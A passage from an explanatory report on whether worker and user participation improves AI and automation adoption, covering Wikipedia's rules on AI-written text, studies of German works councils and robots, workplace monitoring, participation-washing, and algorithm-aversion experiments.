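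No law gave the editors a veto like that of a German works council. The Foundation gave way within days, probably because it depends on unpaid people to keep articles accurate, and they can stop working at any time. It had also faced a revolt in 2013, when, according to MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence Aims to Make Wikipedia Friendlier and Better* (2015), editors opposed an editing screen that worked like a word processor. That screen was meant to make editing easier for newcomers, so editors' resistance does not always protect people outside their group.

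### Rules on AI-written text

The summaries fitted poorly with the AI strategy the Foundation published in April 2025. An extract in The Living Library lists its priorities as helping patrollers with tedious tasks, making information easier to find, translating common topics and guiding new volunteers. The strategy did not rule out AI-written content, but The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate and onboard newcomers* quotes its warning that too much new content would "overwhelm the capacity of the editors to moderate them". Editors would have had to check thousands of summaries as well.

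The Foundation is still pursuing AI features for readers. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) reports that the Foundation has been demonstrating a search tool that would let visitors ask questions in ordinary language.

English Wikipedia's editors could not agree on a general policy on language models, so they first agreed on narrower rules. One lets administrators delete a new page without discussion if it shows obvious signs of unchecked AI writing, such as references to works that do not exist. Another lets editors hide discussion comments that are plainly AI-written. A guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), told editors not to use language models to generate new articles from scratch.

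In March 2026 editors extended the ban to existing articles. They may still use a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as it adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate from another Wikipedia if they know the source language well enough to check the result. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, was worried about AI agents as well as human editors. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles earlier in March. Lebleu said such an agent could "run wild 24 hours per day".

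The vote was 40 to 2, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*. English Wikipedia averaged about 66,000 active editors a month in 2019, so roughly one in 1,600 voted, a far lower turnout than at the Transkribus cooperative's general meetings. Editors who didn't vote may have been content with the proposal or may not have known about it.

Spanish Wikipedia already banned using language models to create or expand articles, without the English policy's explicit exceptions, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*. Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a ban in May with exceptions for proofreading and translation, as InternetUA reports in *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). These decisions suggest that the English vote did not just reflect the views of one small group, although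 editors in different languages read and copy each other's rules.

Enforcing the rules is difficult because nobody can reliably tell AI writing from human writing. Since autumn 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste in text containing a chatbot's hidden markers, but the warning does not appear if they retype the text.

### What editors protected, and what readers may have lost

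The June protest kept unchecked text off the top of articles and won a promise that editors would be able to moderate future AI features. It is unknown how many errors the protest prevented, because the Foundation published results on clicks and opinions but no error rate for the summaries. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, supports the editors' caution. He said in June 2026 that AI's tendency to make things up had lessened but was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

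People make mistakes too, and AI can help find them. Bjork-James describes how the editor Tilman Bayer asked GPT-5 to look for errors in the article featured on the front page each day. Featured articles are among Wikipedia's best, but in a month GPT-5 flagged 56 possible errors, and Bayer confirmed 38, more than one per article on average. The editors' rules allow this use because a person makes the correction, so readers can still get some of the benefits of AI.

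Readers who struggle with long articles may have lost more. A teenager looking up dopamine for homework might have understood a simple summary but given up on the article's own introduction. The pause also stopped the Foundation from learning how a broader group of readers would use the summaries. Editors could have asked for a trial of summaries they had checked first, although the checking would have been a lot of unpaid work.

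Active editors are unusual readers because they write long, careful prose in their spare time and are comfortable reading it. They also have a stake in the decision, since summaries would give them more text to check and might draw attention away from what they have written. Few people who find Wikipedia too difficult are likely to join a policy discussion on one of its technical pages.

However, editors may represent readers' interest in accuracy better than readers' own reactions do. The eight people who tested the dopamine summary trusted it highly, but most readers, unlike an editor who knows the subject, cannot tell whether a fluent paragraph about brain chemistry is right. Editors are less reliable judges of whether the existing introduction is easy enough to understand. The Foundation could test that by showing some readers the introduction and others an editor-checked summary, then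 asking both groups the same questions about dopamine.

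## What experiments and company data show

The cases from Norway to Wikipedia seldom show what would have happened if people had not taken part. Economists have looked for evidence of this in data on thousands of firms. Nearly all of these data concern industrial robots and the digital tools of the 2010s rather than today's AI. The OECD has also studied consultation in a laboratory experiment.

### A simulated system in three German firms

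Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, reports on the OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms. The experiment used a simulated algorithmic management system, and changes to its design affected the firm's productivity and the quality of workers' jobs. Milanez found that workers, managers and works council representatives can agree on a design that, in their judgement, preserves the productivity gains while improving the jobs.

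A shared judgement of this kind is weaker evidence than a measurement of output. Suppose the clinic's manager and works council hold a similar workshop with trial rotas. They agree to raise the penalty *p* for a late shift followed by an early one from €100 to €150, and everyone expects spending on agency nurses to stay the same. They know the clinic and may well be right, but they would need a few months of real rotas and invoices to be sure. People who have just negotiated a compromise also have some reason to think well of it.

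The managers' agreement is still informative, because they had the most reason to object to a change that would slow production. However, conceding in a simulation has no consequences for them. The experiment is good evidence that some designs look better to both sides. It does not show how often real firms would find such a design, or whether staff without a works council would achieve as much. Milanez wants further experiments with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

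### Why representatives might discourage investment, or encourage it

Many economists expect worker representatives to make firms invest less in technology. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, trace this view to the hold-up argument. Suppose the clinic has to spend €30,000 on adapting the rota assistant to its needs, and the assistant will then save €40,000, for a gain of €10,000. Once the clinic has spent the €30,000, it cannot get the money back, and its staff could demand half of the savings in return for their cooperation. The manager would rather pay than switch the assistant off, so the clinic would keep only €20,000 of the savings and lose €10,000 overall. If she foresees this, she won't buy the assistant, and neither the clinic nor its staff will gain anything.

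The argument is weaker if the clinic can resell the equipment, or can run it with so few people that the staff have little bargaining power. German works councils also have no right to negotiate wages, although they can influence an employee's pay grade.

A simpler objection is that participation causes delay. If the assistant would save €40,000 a year, six months of talks with the works council would cost the clinic €20,000 in lost savings. Some investments are worthwhile only if the firm can make them quickly, and a manager who expects long talks may not propose them.

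Other economists expect representation to make new technology more profitable. Workers often know things that would help a new system work well, but they may keep quiet if they fear for their jobs. A receptionist who finds a way to halve her time on bookings has little reason to tell anyone if the clinic might then need fewer receptionists. She can speak more freely if the works council has an agreement that rules out redundancies. Job security also gives her more reason to learn software that only this clinic uses.

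The review by Belloc and colleagues also includes less welcome reasons why represented workers might see more technology. Representatives may push up wages, which makes machines cheaper by comparison. Employers may also automate to weaken a workforce that often strikes. A firm with a works council and many robots could therefore have either good cooperation or a breakdown in relations, so it matters what happens to the workers afterwards.

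### German workers before and after the first robots

In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) followed production workers in Germany whose plants began using industrial robots. They used a large annual survey to identify which plants had a works council and which introduced their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They linked the survey to social security records, which let them follow workers who left their plants.

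The researchers paired each worker in a plant that had introduced new robots with a similar worker in a plant that had never used any. The two had the same sex, type of contract, broad occupation and industry, and their plants were similar in size and pay. Either both plants had a works council or neither did. The sample contained 17,721 workers in 718 plants, with records from four years before the robots arrived to three years after.

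The method compares differences, as this table with invented figures shows.

| Workers still at their plant after three years | Plants with a works council | Plants without one |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that introduced robots | 90% | 87% |
| Similar plants that did not | 86% | 87% |
| Difference | 4 points | 0 points |

The council's estimated effect on the share of workers kept is 4 − 0 = 4 percentage points. This estimate uses the second row because plants with councils might keep more or fewer workers even without robots. Comparing only the two robot plants would put the effect at an extra 3% of workers.

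Workers whose plants introduced robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay than similar workers elsewhere, but only if the plant had a works council. This is a substantial effect, since on average about 12% of the workers left their plant within three years.

Most younger workers who left soon found other jobs, so the councils made the biggest difference to older workers. In plants without a council, the arrival of robots made workers aged 55 and over around 3 percentage points less likely to have any job three years later. A works council made workers of that age about 2 points more likely to be in work.

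Councils did not affect wages on average. But workers in routine manual jobs, which robots can most easily take over, earned about 3.5% more in plants with a council than in plants without one. The gap arose because their wages fell in plants without councils and stayed roughly constant in plants with them. Older workers showed a similar pattern, but the estimate for them was imprecise.

The protection depended on the local labour market. Councils clearly kept more workers in their jobs in the quarter of plants that could most easily find replacements. Where workers were scarce, plants kept them whether or not they had a council. By this logic, a council would add little to the job security of the clinic's nurses if the clinic was already struggling to fill its shifts, but more to that of a receptionist whose job attracted fifty applicants.

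The plants with councils also hired fewer people around the time they introduced robots. Total employment changed similarly in both groups, so the councils seem to have protected existing workers partly at the expense of people who might have joined. The Hollywood writers' contract raised a similar concern about newcomers, and in both cases outsiders had no vote.

These are some of the best figures available on whether worker representation improves workers' lives, because they come from official records rather than opinions. They don't show that councils influenced how the robots worked, since a council could have produced the same result just by obtaining a promise of no dismissals.

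### Better robots, more training and higher productivity

Findeisen and colleagues examined whether councils also affected the technology itself. They compared up to 187 plants that had recently introduced their first robots, adjusting for size, industry, age and the share of highly skilled workers. Plants with and without councils had about the same number of robots per worker, but the share of robots behind safety fences was 17 percentage points higher in plants with councils.

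The researchers treat a fence as a sign of quality because robots that need one are usually larger, more versatile and more productive than those that work beside people. This is quality from the firm's point of view. A worker might prefer a fenced robot because it keeps her safe, or a small one because she can direct it herself, but the survey had no question about workers' preferences.

Plants with councils also trained more of their workers and produced more per worker.

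| Plants with a works council compared with those without | Before the first robots | Around their arrival | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers who received training | 5 points higher | 15 points higher | 7 points higher |
| Value added per worker | 12% higher | 16% higher | 30% higher |

The spike in training fits the idea that councils get employers to retrain people for new equipment. The 15-point gap is large, because on average only about 30% of workers in these plants received training in a year. The gap was similar for low-skilled and high-skilled workers.

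Only the 15 points and the 30% are statistically significant, so chance could easily explain the other figures. Given the published margin of error, value added per worker before the robots arrived could have been anywhere from 17% lower to 52% higher in plants with councils than in plants without them. The gap may therefore have widened from 12% to 30%, or it may have been about 30% all along. Findeisen and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, not causal.

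If productivity did grow faster, this may be because councils discouraged weak projects. Suppose one robot would save a plant €20,000 a year and another €80,000, and each would replace two workers. If the council makes the plant spend €30,000 retraining each pair, only the second robot saves money in the first year. The average gain from new robots would then be higher in plants with councils, even though the council had improved neither robot. Economists call projects like the first robot "so-so" automation because they replace workers without making the firm much more productive.

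Stopping such projects would benefit workers. But if councils did this, plants with councils should be less likely to introduce robots, and the researchers found no such difference. Councils may also have made some projects more attractive, for instance by making retraining easier, so that the two effects cancelled out, but the data are not enough to tell.

Some earlier research supports the main result about jobs. Findeisen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dauth and others in which job losses from robots in Germany were concentrated in regions with low union membership.

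### Digital tools in Europe and at Italy's 15-employee threshold

Belloc and colleagues studied a wider range of technology in more countries, using a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 European workplaces with at least ten employees. About a quarter of the workplaces had employee representation, meaning a works council, union body or similar institution. Some 7% used robots and 45% used data analysis to improve production or services.

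After controlling for size, industry, country and several other characteristics, the researchers found that workplaces with representation were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use data analysis. These differences are modest, but they are the opposite of what we would expect from hold-up and delay.

The survey also asked managers how much influence the representatives had on training, working time or the organisation of work. Workplaces where managers reported moderate or great influence were about 8 points more likely to use data analysis than those without representation. Where managers reported little influence, there was hardly any difference. This suggests that active representation matters more than simply having a council. It could also mean that managers who get on well with their staff both credit the representatives with influence and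 find it easier to introduce software.

Belloc and colleagues found little support for the less welcome explanations. Past strikes did not explain the link between representation and technology. Representation was more closely associated with robots in industries with more unpleasant and physically demanding work, which workers may be glad to hand over.

This correlation cannot show what would happen if a firm without representatives acquired some. To investigate this, the researchers used an Italian law that requires employers with more than 15 employees to accept a workplace representative body if their workers ask for one. Firms with 14 and 17 employees are probably much alike, so a sharp difference between firms just above and just below the threshold may be due to the law.

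The study compared 1,170 firms at or just above the threshold with 1,242 just below it. Firms at or above it were 9.3 percentage points more likely to have a representative body, 5.7 points more likely to have invested in advanced digital tools, and 5.8 points more likely to have changed how they produced things. They also trained a slightly larger share of their workers and dismissed slightly fewer. Investment in robots, which few firms of this size buy, did not differ significantly.

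The effect on digital tools looks suspiciously large given how few firms gained representatives. If representatives alone caused the extra investment, having them would need to make a firm about 61 percentage points (5.7 ÷ 9.3) more likely to invest. That is hard to believe when only about 38% of all the firms in the data invested in such tools. Leaving out firms with exactly 15 employees lowers the implied effect to about 32 points, which is still many times the difference in the European survey.

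One possible explanation is that employers train and inform their staff better once the staff could demand representatives, even if they never do. Other rules also change at 15 employees, including protection against unfair dismissal and access to a public scheme that supports wages when a firm restructures. Belloc and colleagues took such rules into account, and reforms in 2012 and 2014 had reduced the difference in dismissal protection, but the rules' influence is difficult to remove completely.

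The results also depend on which firms are included. Without firms with exactly 15 employees, the difference in digital tools shrinks to 4 points and the difference in training is no longer significant. When firms further from the threshold are included, representation appears to increase investment in robots too, but the larger and smaller firms in that comparison are less alike to begin with.

The category of "advanced digital tools" is also very broad. It covers big data, virtual reality, connected devices and cybersecurity, so a firm could qualify by protecting its computers against hackers, which few workers would need to negotiate over. The Italian data make it unlikely that representatives in small firms block digital investment in general, but they provide little evidence about software that plans shifts or rates people.

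### German firms with less digital equipment

*Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2018) used a 2016 survey in which managers rated their workplace's digital equipment from 1 to 10, compared with others in their industry. Allowing for other characteristics, managers rated workplaces with a works council at 5.8 and those without one at 6.1.

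This small gap is the reverse of the one in the unadjusted answers, where workplaces with councils seemed better equipped. Those workplaces were also more interested in digital technology. Only 11% said they had not dealt with it at all, compared with 27% of workplaces without councils.

The reversal is due to selection, meaning that firms with works councils differ from other firms in ways that also affect their use of technology. The most obvious difference is size. In 2015, only 9% of employees in German workplaces with 5 to 50 staff had a works council, compared with 89% in those with more than 500. Larger firms also use more technology. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 23% of German firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI in 2025, compared with as many as 57% of larger ones.

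Firm size alone can create a strong but misleading link between works councils and AI use. In the invented example below, councils have no effect. Each small firm has a 20% chance of using AI and each large firm a 60% chance, whether or not it has a council.

| | With a works council | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 20 of 100 use AI | 180 of 900 use AI |
| Large firms | 54 of 90 use AI | 6 of 10 use AI |
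| All firms | 74 of 190 (39%) | 186 of 910 (20%) |

Firms with councils are almost twice as likely to use AI because more of them are large. The difference disappears among firms of similar size. Genz and colleagues also adjusted for size, as well as industry, region, profits, competition and other characteristics, and gave more weight to workplaces without a council that most resembled workplaces with one. The gap of 0.3 points remained.

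Researchers can adjust only for characteristics they can observe. A patient, well-organised manager may both get on with a works council and choose good software, but official records don't measure patience. Employees also sometimes elect a council because they have heard that the firm is planning new technology, so the technology may have led to the council rather than the other way round. Genz and colleagues checked for this by leaving out recently founded councils and got much the same results, but they still decline to draw conclusions about cause and effect.

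Their most interesting result concerns physically heavy work. Where nobody did such work, workplaces with a council rated their equipment at 5.9 and those without one at 6.3. Where everybody did, the ratings were 5.7 with a council and 5.6 without. Councils may therefore resist some technology but welcome machines that reduce physical strain. The evidence for this is thin, because everybody did heavy work in only 46 workplaces, and the pattern in equipment was no longer statistically significant once the researchers gave more weight to similar workplaces. The pattern did hold for how intensively firms had dealt with the subject.

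A lower rating for equipment is hard to interpret. One explanation that Genz and colleagues consider is that German works councils can veto technology capable of monitoring staff. The rating could fall by the same amount whether a council had blocked software that timed people's toilet breaks, which would leave staff better off, or delayed a useful booking system for two years. Managers also rated their own firms, and a manager who has to discuss every system with a council may give a lower rating because they are more aware of what is missing.

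The conflict with Belloc and colleagues' findings may be smaller than it appears, because they asked whether firms used particular technologies, whereas Genz and colleagues asked managers how well equipped they considered themselves. The differences found in both studies are also small. Together, the studies give employers little reason to fear that a council will stop them from modernising, but they don't rule out delays to particular projects.

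### More monitoring where workers have representatives

*Contested Transparency* (Burdin, Dughera and colleagues, 2023) examines a practice that workers often dislike, the use of data analysis to monitor their performance. About 27% of workplaces in the European survey did this. Those with employee representation were 3.6 percentage points more likely to do so than similar workplaces without it, and were also more likely to have expanded their monitoring in the previous three years.

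Burdin and colleagues explain this finding with a model of an employer deciding whether to buy monitoring software. The software helps the employer organise work better and makes it easier to threaten slow workers with dismissal. But workers who dislike being watched may lose interest in their work or stop trusting their manager, and then make less effort.

Worker representatives can weaken both the threat of dismissal and the resentment that monitoring causes. Suppose monitoring software costs €50 per worker. For each worker, the employer gains €100 from better organisation and €60 from the threat of dismissal, but loses €120 to resentment. The net gain of €40 is less than the software costs, so the employer does not buy it. A works agreement that restricts the use of the data might reduce the value of the threat to €20 and the cost of resentment to €40. The gain is then 100 + 20 − 40 =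 €80, and the software is worth buying. If the agreement reduced the cost of resentment only to €100, the gain would be €20 and the employer would still refuse. We therefore cannot predict from the model alone whether representatives lead to more monitoring or less.

The survey gives the explanation some support, because the link between representation and monitoring was stronger in workplaces where many employees regularly had to solve unfamiliar problems. Earlier research suggests that monitoring reduces effort most in such jobs, so representatives would have more resentment to prevent there. Other results fit less well. If representatives made monitoring less useful as a threat, one would expect employers to buy less of it where representatives strongly influenced dismissals, but Burdin and colleagues did not find this.

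A comparison of workplaces just above and below the legal size thresholds for representation in several European countries also found more monitoring above them. This test is less reliable than the Italian one because the survey measured size, representation and monitoring at the same time, and counted the employees at one site even where the law counts those of the whole firm.

The survey question also covers very different practices. Deutsche Telekom, which analyses call centre performance but shows managers only group results, would presumably answer yes, as would a company that ranked every agent by name and dismissed the slowest. If representation leads some employers with no monitoring to introduce a restricted form, and others to restrict monitoring that was harsh, the survey records only the first change, so it can't show whether workers with representatives are better or worse off.

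Burdin and colleagues cite research by Grund and others (2023) on older practices such as formal appraisals. In that research, works councils made these practices easier to adopt and increased job satisfaction. This hints that people may tolerate being assessed more readily when someone they elected has checked the rules. Finding out whether the rules had become fairer or only more acceptable would require data on the rules themselves.

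### From robots to AI

The results on robots may not carry over to AI. A plant installs a robot on a particular date, in view of the people whose work it will take over, whereas an update could let the rota assistant text nurses at six in the morning without anyone on the works council noticing. Robots also mostly replace routine manual work, so Findeisen and colleagues studied production workers. A displaced office clerk whose job consisted of writing letters may have quite different prospects from those of a 57-year-old machine operator.

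Employees can also start using AI without any investment by their employer. ZEW's *Employees Use AI* reports that employers in Germany did not introduce most of the AI applications their staff use. The arguments about hold-up and delay assume that a firm is deciding whether to buy something, so they hardly apply to a nurse who asks a chatbot on her own phone to explain a blood test. Her works council also has no purchase to negotiate over, so it has no occasion to ask for training in return.

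Evidence specific to AI is still mostly correlational. OECD's *AI and work* reports surveys of employers and workers in which both training and consultation were associated with better outcomes for workers. But employers who consult their staff about AI may also treat them better in other ways. The Weizenbaum survey by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack can't show whether consultation itself improves outcomes, because it covers only firms with works councils.

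A larger study, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, began in November 2025 and runs until September 2028. Its researchers are combining official records on German firms with new surveys of employers to learn whether works councils affect which kinds of AI firms adopt and how they use it. The project page does not list any results yet.

Asking how firms use AI would be a clear improvement on counting robots or asking managers to rate their equipment. Two clinics with the same assistant would look identical in most existing data, even if one used sickness records to allocate weekend shifts and the other had agreed with its works council not to. The Oxford researchers will still face selection problems, since employees decide whether to elect a council. To distinguish the two clinics, they would also need to ask about specific data and permissions, and an employer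 filling in a questionnaire may not know the assistant's settings.

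## The case that participation mainly supplies legitimacy

Sceptics argue that an employer can usually get staff to accept a system without improving it. Suppose the clinic's manager wants fewer complaints about the rota. Raising the penalty *p* for a late shift followed by an early one might mean hiring an agency nurse ten more times a year, which would cost €4,000. Letting each nurse move one shift a month by half an hour would cost almost nothing. If either step would raise the share of staff who call the rota fair from 45% to 70%, a manager who watches her budget will let nurses move their shifts.

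This motive is old. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (Cha, Wieczorek and Wong, 2026) cites an earlier distinction between efficiency that raises output and efficiency that reduces workers' resistance. Employers who mainly want less resistance will probably ask people late, about minor matters, and only when they need those people's cooperation. Much of the evidence on AI projects fits this prediction.

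### Small questions, asked late

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing". They point out that designers have used participatory methods where they expected the public to resist a product, and that development agencies have used them to overcome local opposition to their schemes. Some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, but the experts may hold the workshops and then ignore what people say.

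Sloane and her co-authors also count as participation the unpaid work that people do for AI systems, often without knowing it, such as labelling photos to prove to a website that they are human. The clinic's nurses would be doing such work if the vendor used their corrections to the rota to improve its product. The paper relies on examples, so it does not show how common any of this is.

Delgado and colleagues searched a large library of computing research and the proceedings of leading AI conferences for papers that combined terms such as "co-design" and "machine learning", then repeated the search with broader terms. They kept the 80 papers that described designing a particular AI system with participatory methods, and left out those that only recommended or criticised participation. Two of the researchers coded why each project involved people, who they were, what they could influence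 and how they took part. They found that few projects opened the model to discussion and that most involved people only briefly.

| What the projects did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Researchers asked for people's preferences or values, for instance in surveys or interviews | 68 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| The project aimed to let participants shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
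| People from the community took part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Participants discussed early on how they should take part | 0 |

The researchers also interviewed 12 of the 23 people they invited who had written these papers. Several had wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time, the money or their managers' support. One described having to "fight more with management". Another admitted that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours, but thought this better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a token exercise can replace a more serious one.

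The interviews suggest that tight deadlines and fixed targets can keep participation narrow even when the people running a project mean well. The 80 projects may make ordinary practice look better than it is, because the people who wrote them up cared enough about participation to do so. However, most participants had no legal rights like those of a German works council, so the figures are weak evidence about workplaces where staff have such rights.

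A later study of commercial practice, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025), surveyed 130 people who develop AI, mostly recruited through a paid research platform, and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, but 11% had involved such people. Developers were not significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it.

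The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which usually come after someone has settled the system's objective. None of the ten interviewees had worked out an objective with users or other affected people. One described pressure from management to "try and get the answers that we want".

Even so, only 14% of the survey's respondents said they involved people to increase public trust, while 58% wanted to understand people's needs. Their main aim was to make a product that customers would buy, rather than to look good. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes a similar pattern among large American companies that adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. The products improved, but the people who helped design them gained little power and did not necessarily benefit.

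The choice between better systems and mere legitimacy leaves out the possibility that participation improves a system for only some of the people it affects. The rota assistant's vendor might test it thoroughly with practice managers, who decide whether to buy it, and make it much faster for them to use without doing anything for the nurses it schedules.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects. It includes only projects with a documented way for affected people or frontline staff to influence decisions, so it cannot show how common such influence is. Even among these projects, people took part in developing the model in only 9 (7%), though they took part in defining the problem in 85.

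### How little control it takes

The sceptics' best evidence comes from experiments in which people had very little control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) asked people to predict how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each of 20 students and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how much people who chose the model could change its predictions.

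| What people could change if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| **First experiment, 288 people in a laboratory** | |
| Nothing | 32% |
| Up to 10 of the 20 predictions, by any amount | 73% |
| Every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| **Second experiment, 816 people online** | |
| Nothing | 47% |
| Every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Every prediction, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
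| Every prediction, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Letting people adjust a model's predictions by up to two percentiles raised use of the model almost as much as letting them adjust by up to ten, although two percentiles can do very little to correct a model that is off by 17.5 percentiles. People given the two-percentile limit changed each prediction by only 1.3 percentiles on average. In a third experiment, people were about equally satisfied whether they could adjust the model by up to ten percentiles or without limit.

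Control may not have to be real to increase trust. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports an earlier study in which people got buttons that supposedly regulated their social media content. This illusory control increased their trust in the system and their feeling of being in control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), a follow-up to the work on forecasts, suggests that a tangible sense of control may matter more to people than seeing how a model works.

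By this reasoning, the half-hour could win over the clinic's nurses. But the participants in the forecasting experiments were predicting strangers' test scores and had no personal stake in the model. The experiments also measured whether people would use a forecast, not whether they would accept a decision as rightfully made. A nurse who goes home at ten and starts again at seven may be harder to win over, especially after six months.

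### When acceptance is useful

Acceptance also had benefits in these experiments. People who could adjust the model made better predictions and earned more because they used it more often, even though the model itself was no better. In the third experiment, those who chose to stay within ten percentiles of the model missed by 17.9 on average, compared with 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgment.

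Whether more acceptance is good therefore depends on the system. In the invented example below, people who ignore the model are off by 24 percentiles. The model is off by 18 in one case and 30 in the other.

| Share of people who use the model | Average error with the good model | Average error with the bad model |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 22.1 | 25.9 |
| 76% | 19.4 | 28.6 |

The same rise in acceptance reduces errors when the model is good and increases them when it is bad. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson report four studies in which 1,445 online workers did a simple image-sorting task with advice from an AI. Many followed the advice even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this partly to social pressure, because people regard algorithms as legitimate authorities at work. A consultation that makes an AI rota assistant seem more legitimate could likewise discourage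 a nurse from reporting an unsafe shift.

*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* describes Kawaguchi's field experiment in Japan with an algorithm that recommended which drinks a company should stock in its vending machines, updating its choices each week based on sales. The algorithm increased revenue in simulations but not in the field, because workers mostly ignored its advice. Kawaguchi also tested a version that gave workers a small say by using their forecasts of how new products would sell. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2023), this made workers slightly more willing to follow the algorithm.

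An earlier summary, HKUST (2022), adds that high-performing workers were more likely than others to ignore the algorithm's original advice, but more likely to follow its advice once it used their forecasts. This fits both claims about participation. The workers may have liked being asked. But their forecasts also changed the algorithm's starting point, and good workers may know which drinks sell outside a given office. If a worker expected a new green tea to sell 40 cans a week and the algorithm would otherwise have assumed 25, its first recommendations might have been better with her forecast. Her influence would then have shrunk as sales figures came in.

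The workers ignored the advice mainly because it gave them more work. A manager could treat this as resistance to overcome, or as a sign that the algorithm should account for the effort of restocking a machine. Asking workers for sales forecasts addressed their resistance but did not necessarily make the algorithm account for their effort. Sceptics could fairly argue that the workers were given a say about drink sales when they were more concerned about their workload.

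### When employers act on what they hear

Two field experiments outside AI suggest that involving staff can improve results as well as attitudes. *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2024) studied a large German bakery chain where many workers disliked the checklists that management used to monitor them. The researchers asked workers and managers how useful each checklist was and how long it took. The company then dropped two of the most time-consuming and least useful checklists in a randomly chosen half of its shops. In those shops, sales rose and far fewer shop managers left, with no measurable increase in problems.

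Because the company chose the shops at random, dropping the checklists very probably caused the improvement. But the experiment tested the effect of acting on staff's answers, not of asking for them. A chain that ran the same survey but kept every checklist would not have seen the improvement.

Brahm et al. (2026), in *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance*, ran a much larger experiment with 12,761 small and medium-sized firms. They encouraged owners or managers to work with employees on safety. Training increased, and accidents became rarer and less severe. Legitimacy alone can't easily explain this, since workers could feel better about their employer's safety rules and still have as many accidents.

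The two experiments dealt with matters on which employers and staff could both gain, as did the designs that managers and works councils agreed on in the OECD's simulation. Consultation can work well in such cases. Wikipedia's engineers had no legal duty to correct the Italian word list, but they did so because they and the editors both wanted fewer mistakes.

When interests conflict, an employer can listen carefully to workers and still gain by refusing their requests. The railway repairers in Örebro gained little from seats on management's project groups and more from demanding a halt, and Deutsche Telekom's works council negotiated much more specific limits than the company's own guidelines contained. These cases have no control groups, but they suggest the sceptical account applies much better to consultation than to binding rights.

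### Who gets heard

Binding rights mainly protect the people who hold them. Suppose the clinic's rota contains twelve late-earlies a month, eight for permanent nurses and four for agency nurses. The works council wins a limit of three for the permanent staff, and the software gives the other nine to agency nurses, so the total stays at twelve. A survey of the permanent nurses would show a great improvement, but an agency nurse who comes in for single shifts would have had no vote on the council and would not be surveyed.

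Job applicants have a similar problem. In Germany the works council must agree to guidelines on hiring, but it is elected by people who already work at the clinic. If the nurses dislike evening shifts, they may be happy for recruitment software to favour candidates who can work every evening. A single parent rejected by the software is unlikely to learn that staff had a say in its settings.

Representatives can also differ from the employees who elected them. A council of day workers may bargain hard about weekend work and overlook a problem that occurs only at night. The clinic's council could reduce this risk by asking workers on each shift separately what they want before negotiations begin.

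Patients and customers usually depend on others to speak for them. Delgado and colleagues found projects in which teachers stood in for children, and one in which trained actors played patients to help design a health counselling chatbot. Other researchers relied on colleagues with backgrounds similar to the intended users', or trained models on people's preferences, as the Pittsburgh food charity's researchers did. One interviewee regretted starting with the people who were easiest to contact, because the project had left out those it most wanted to help.

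Stand-ins are sometimes unavoidable, for example when the law does not let children decide for themselves. They are safer when someone also checks what happens to the people they represent. The clinic could record waiting times and cancelled appointments before and after it changes *p*, to see whether nurses get better shifts at patients' expense. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) extends the concern to people with less obvious links to a system, including those who supply its data. At the clinic, these might be former nurses whose shifts the vendor used to train the assistant.

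The sceptics' evidence does not count against the view that people are owed a say whatever the results. But anyone who holds that view should object to unequal representation. If the rota's effect on a nurse's life entitles her to a say, then agency nurses, applicants and patients have a claim too. An employer who listens only to people who could disrupt the introduction of the system is not acting on this principle.

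### How to tell influence from ceremony

An observer can start by checking which decisions were still open on the day staff joined the discussion. If a clinic signed a vendor's contract on 3 March and first told staff on 10 March, staff had no part in choosing the product. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on a range of participatory projects to argue that late consultation often feels tokenistic, because people can no longer influence the basic design. But some settings can still be changed after the purchase. Spanish Wikipedia's editors, for example, stopped a bot that was already running, and its successor had a higher threshold.

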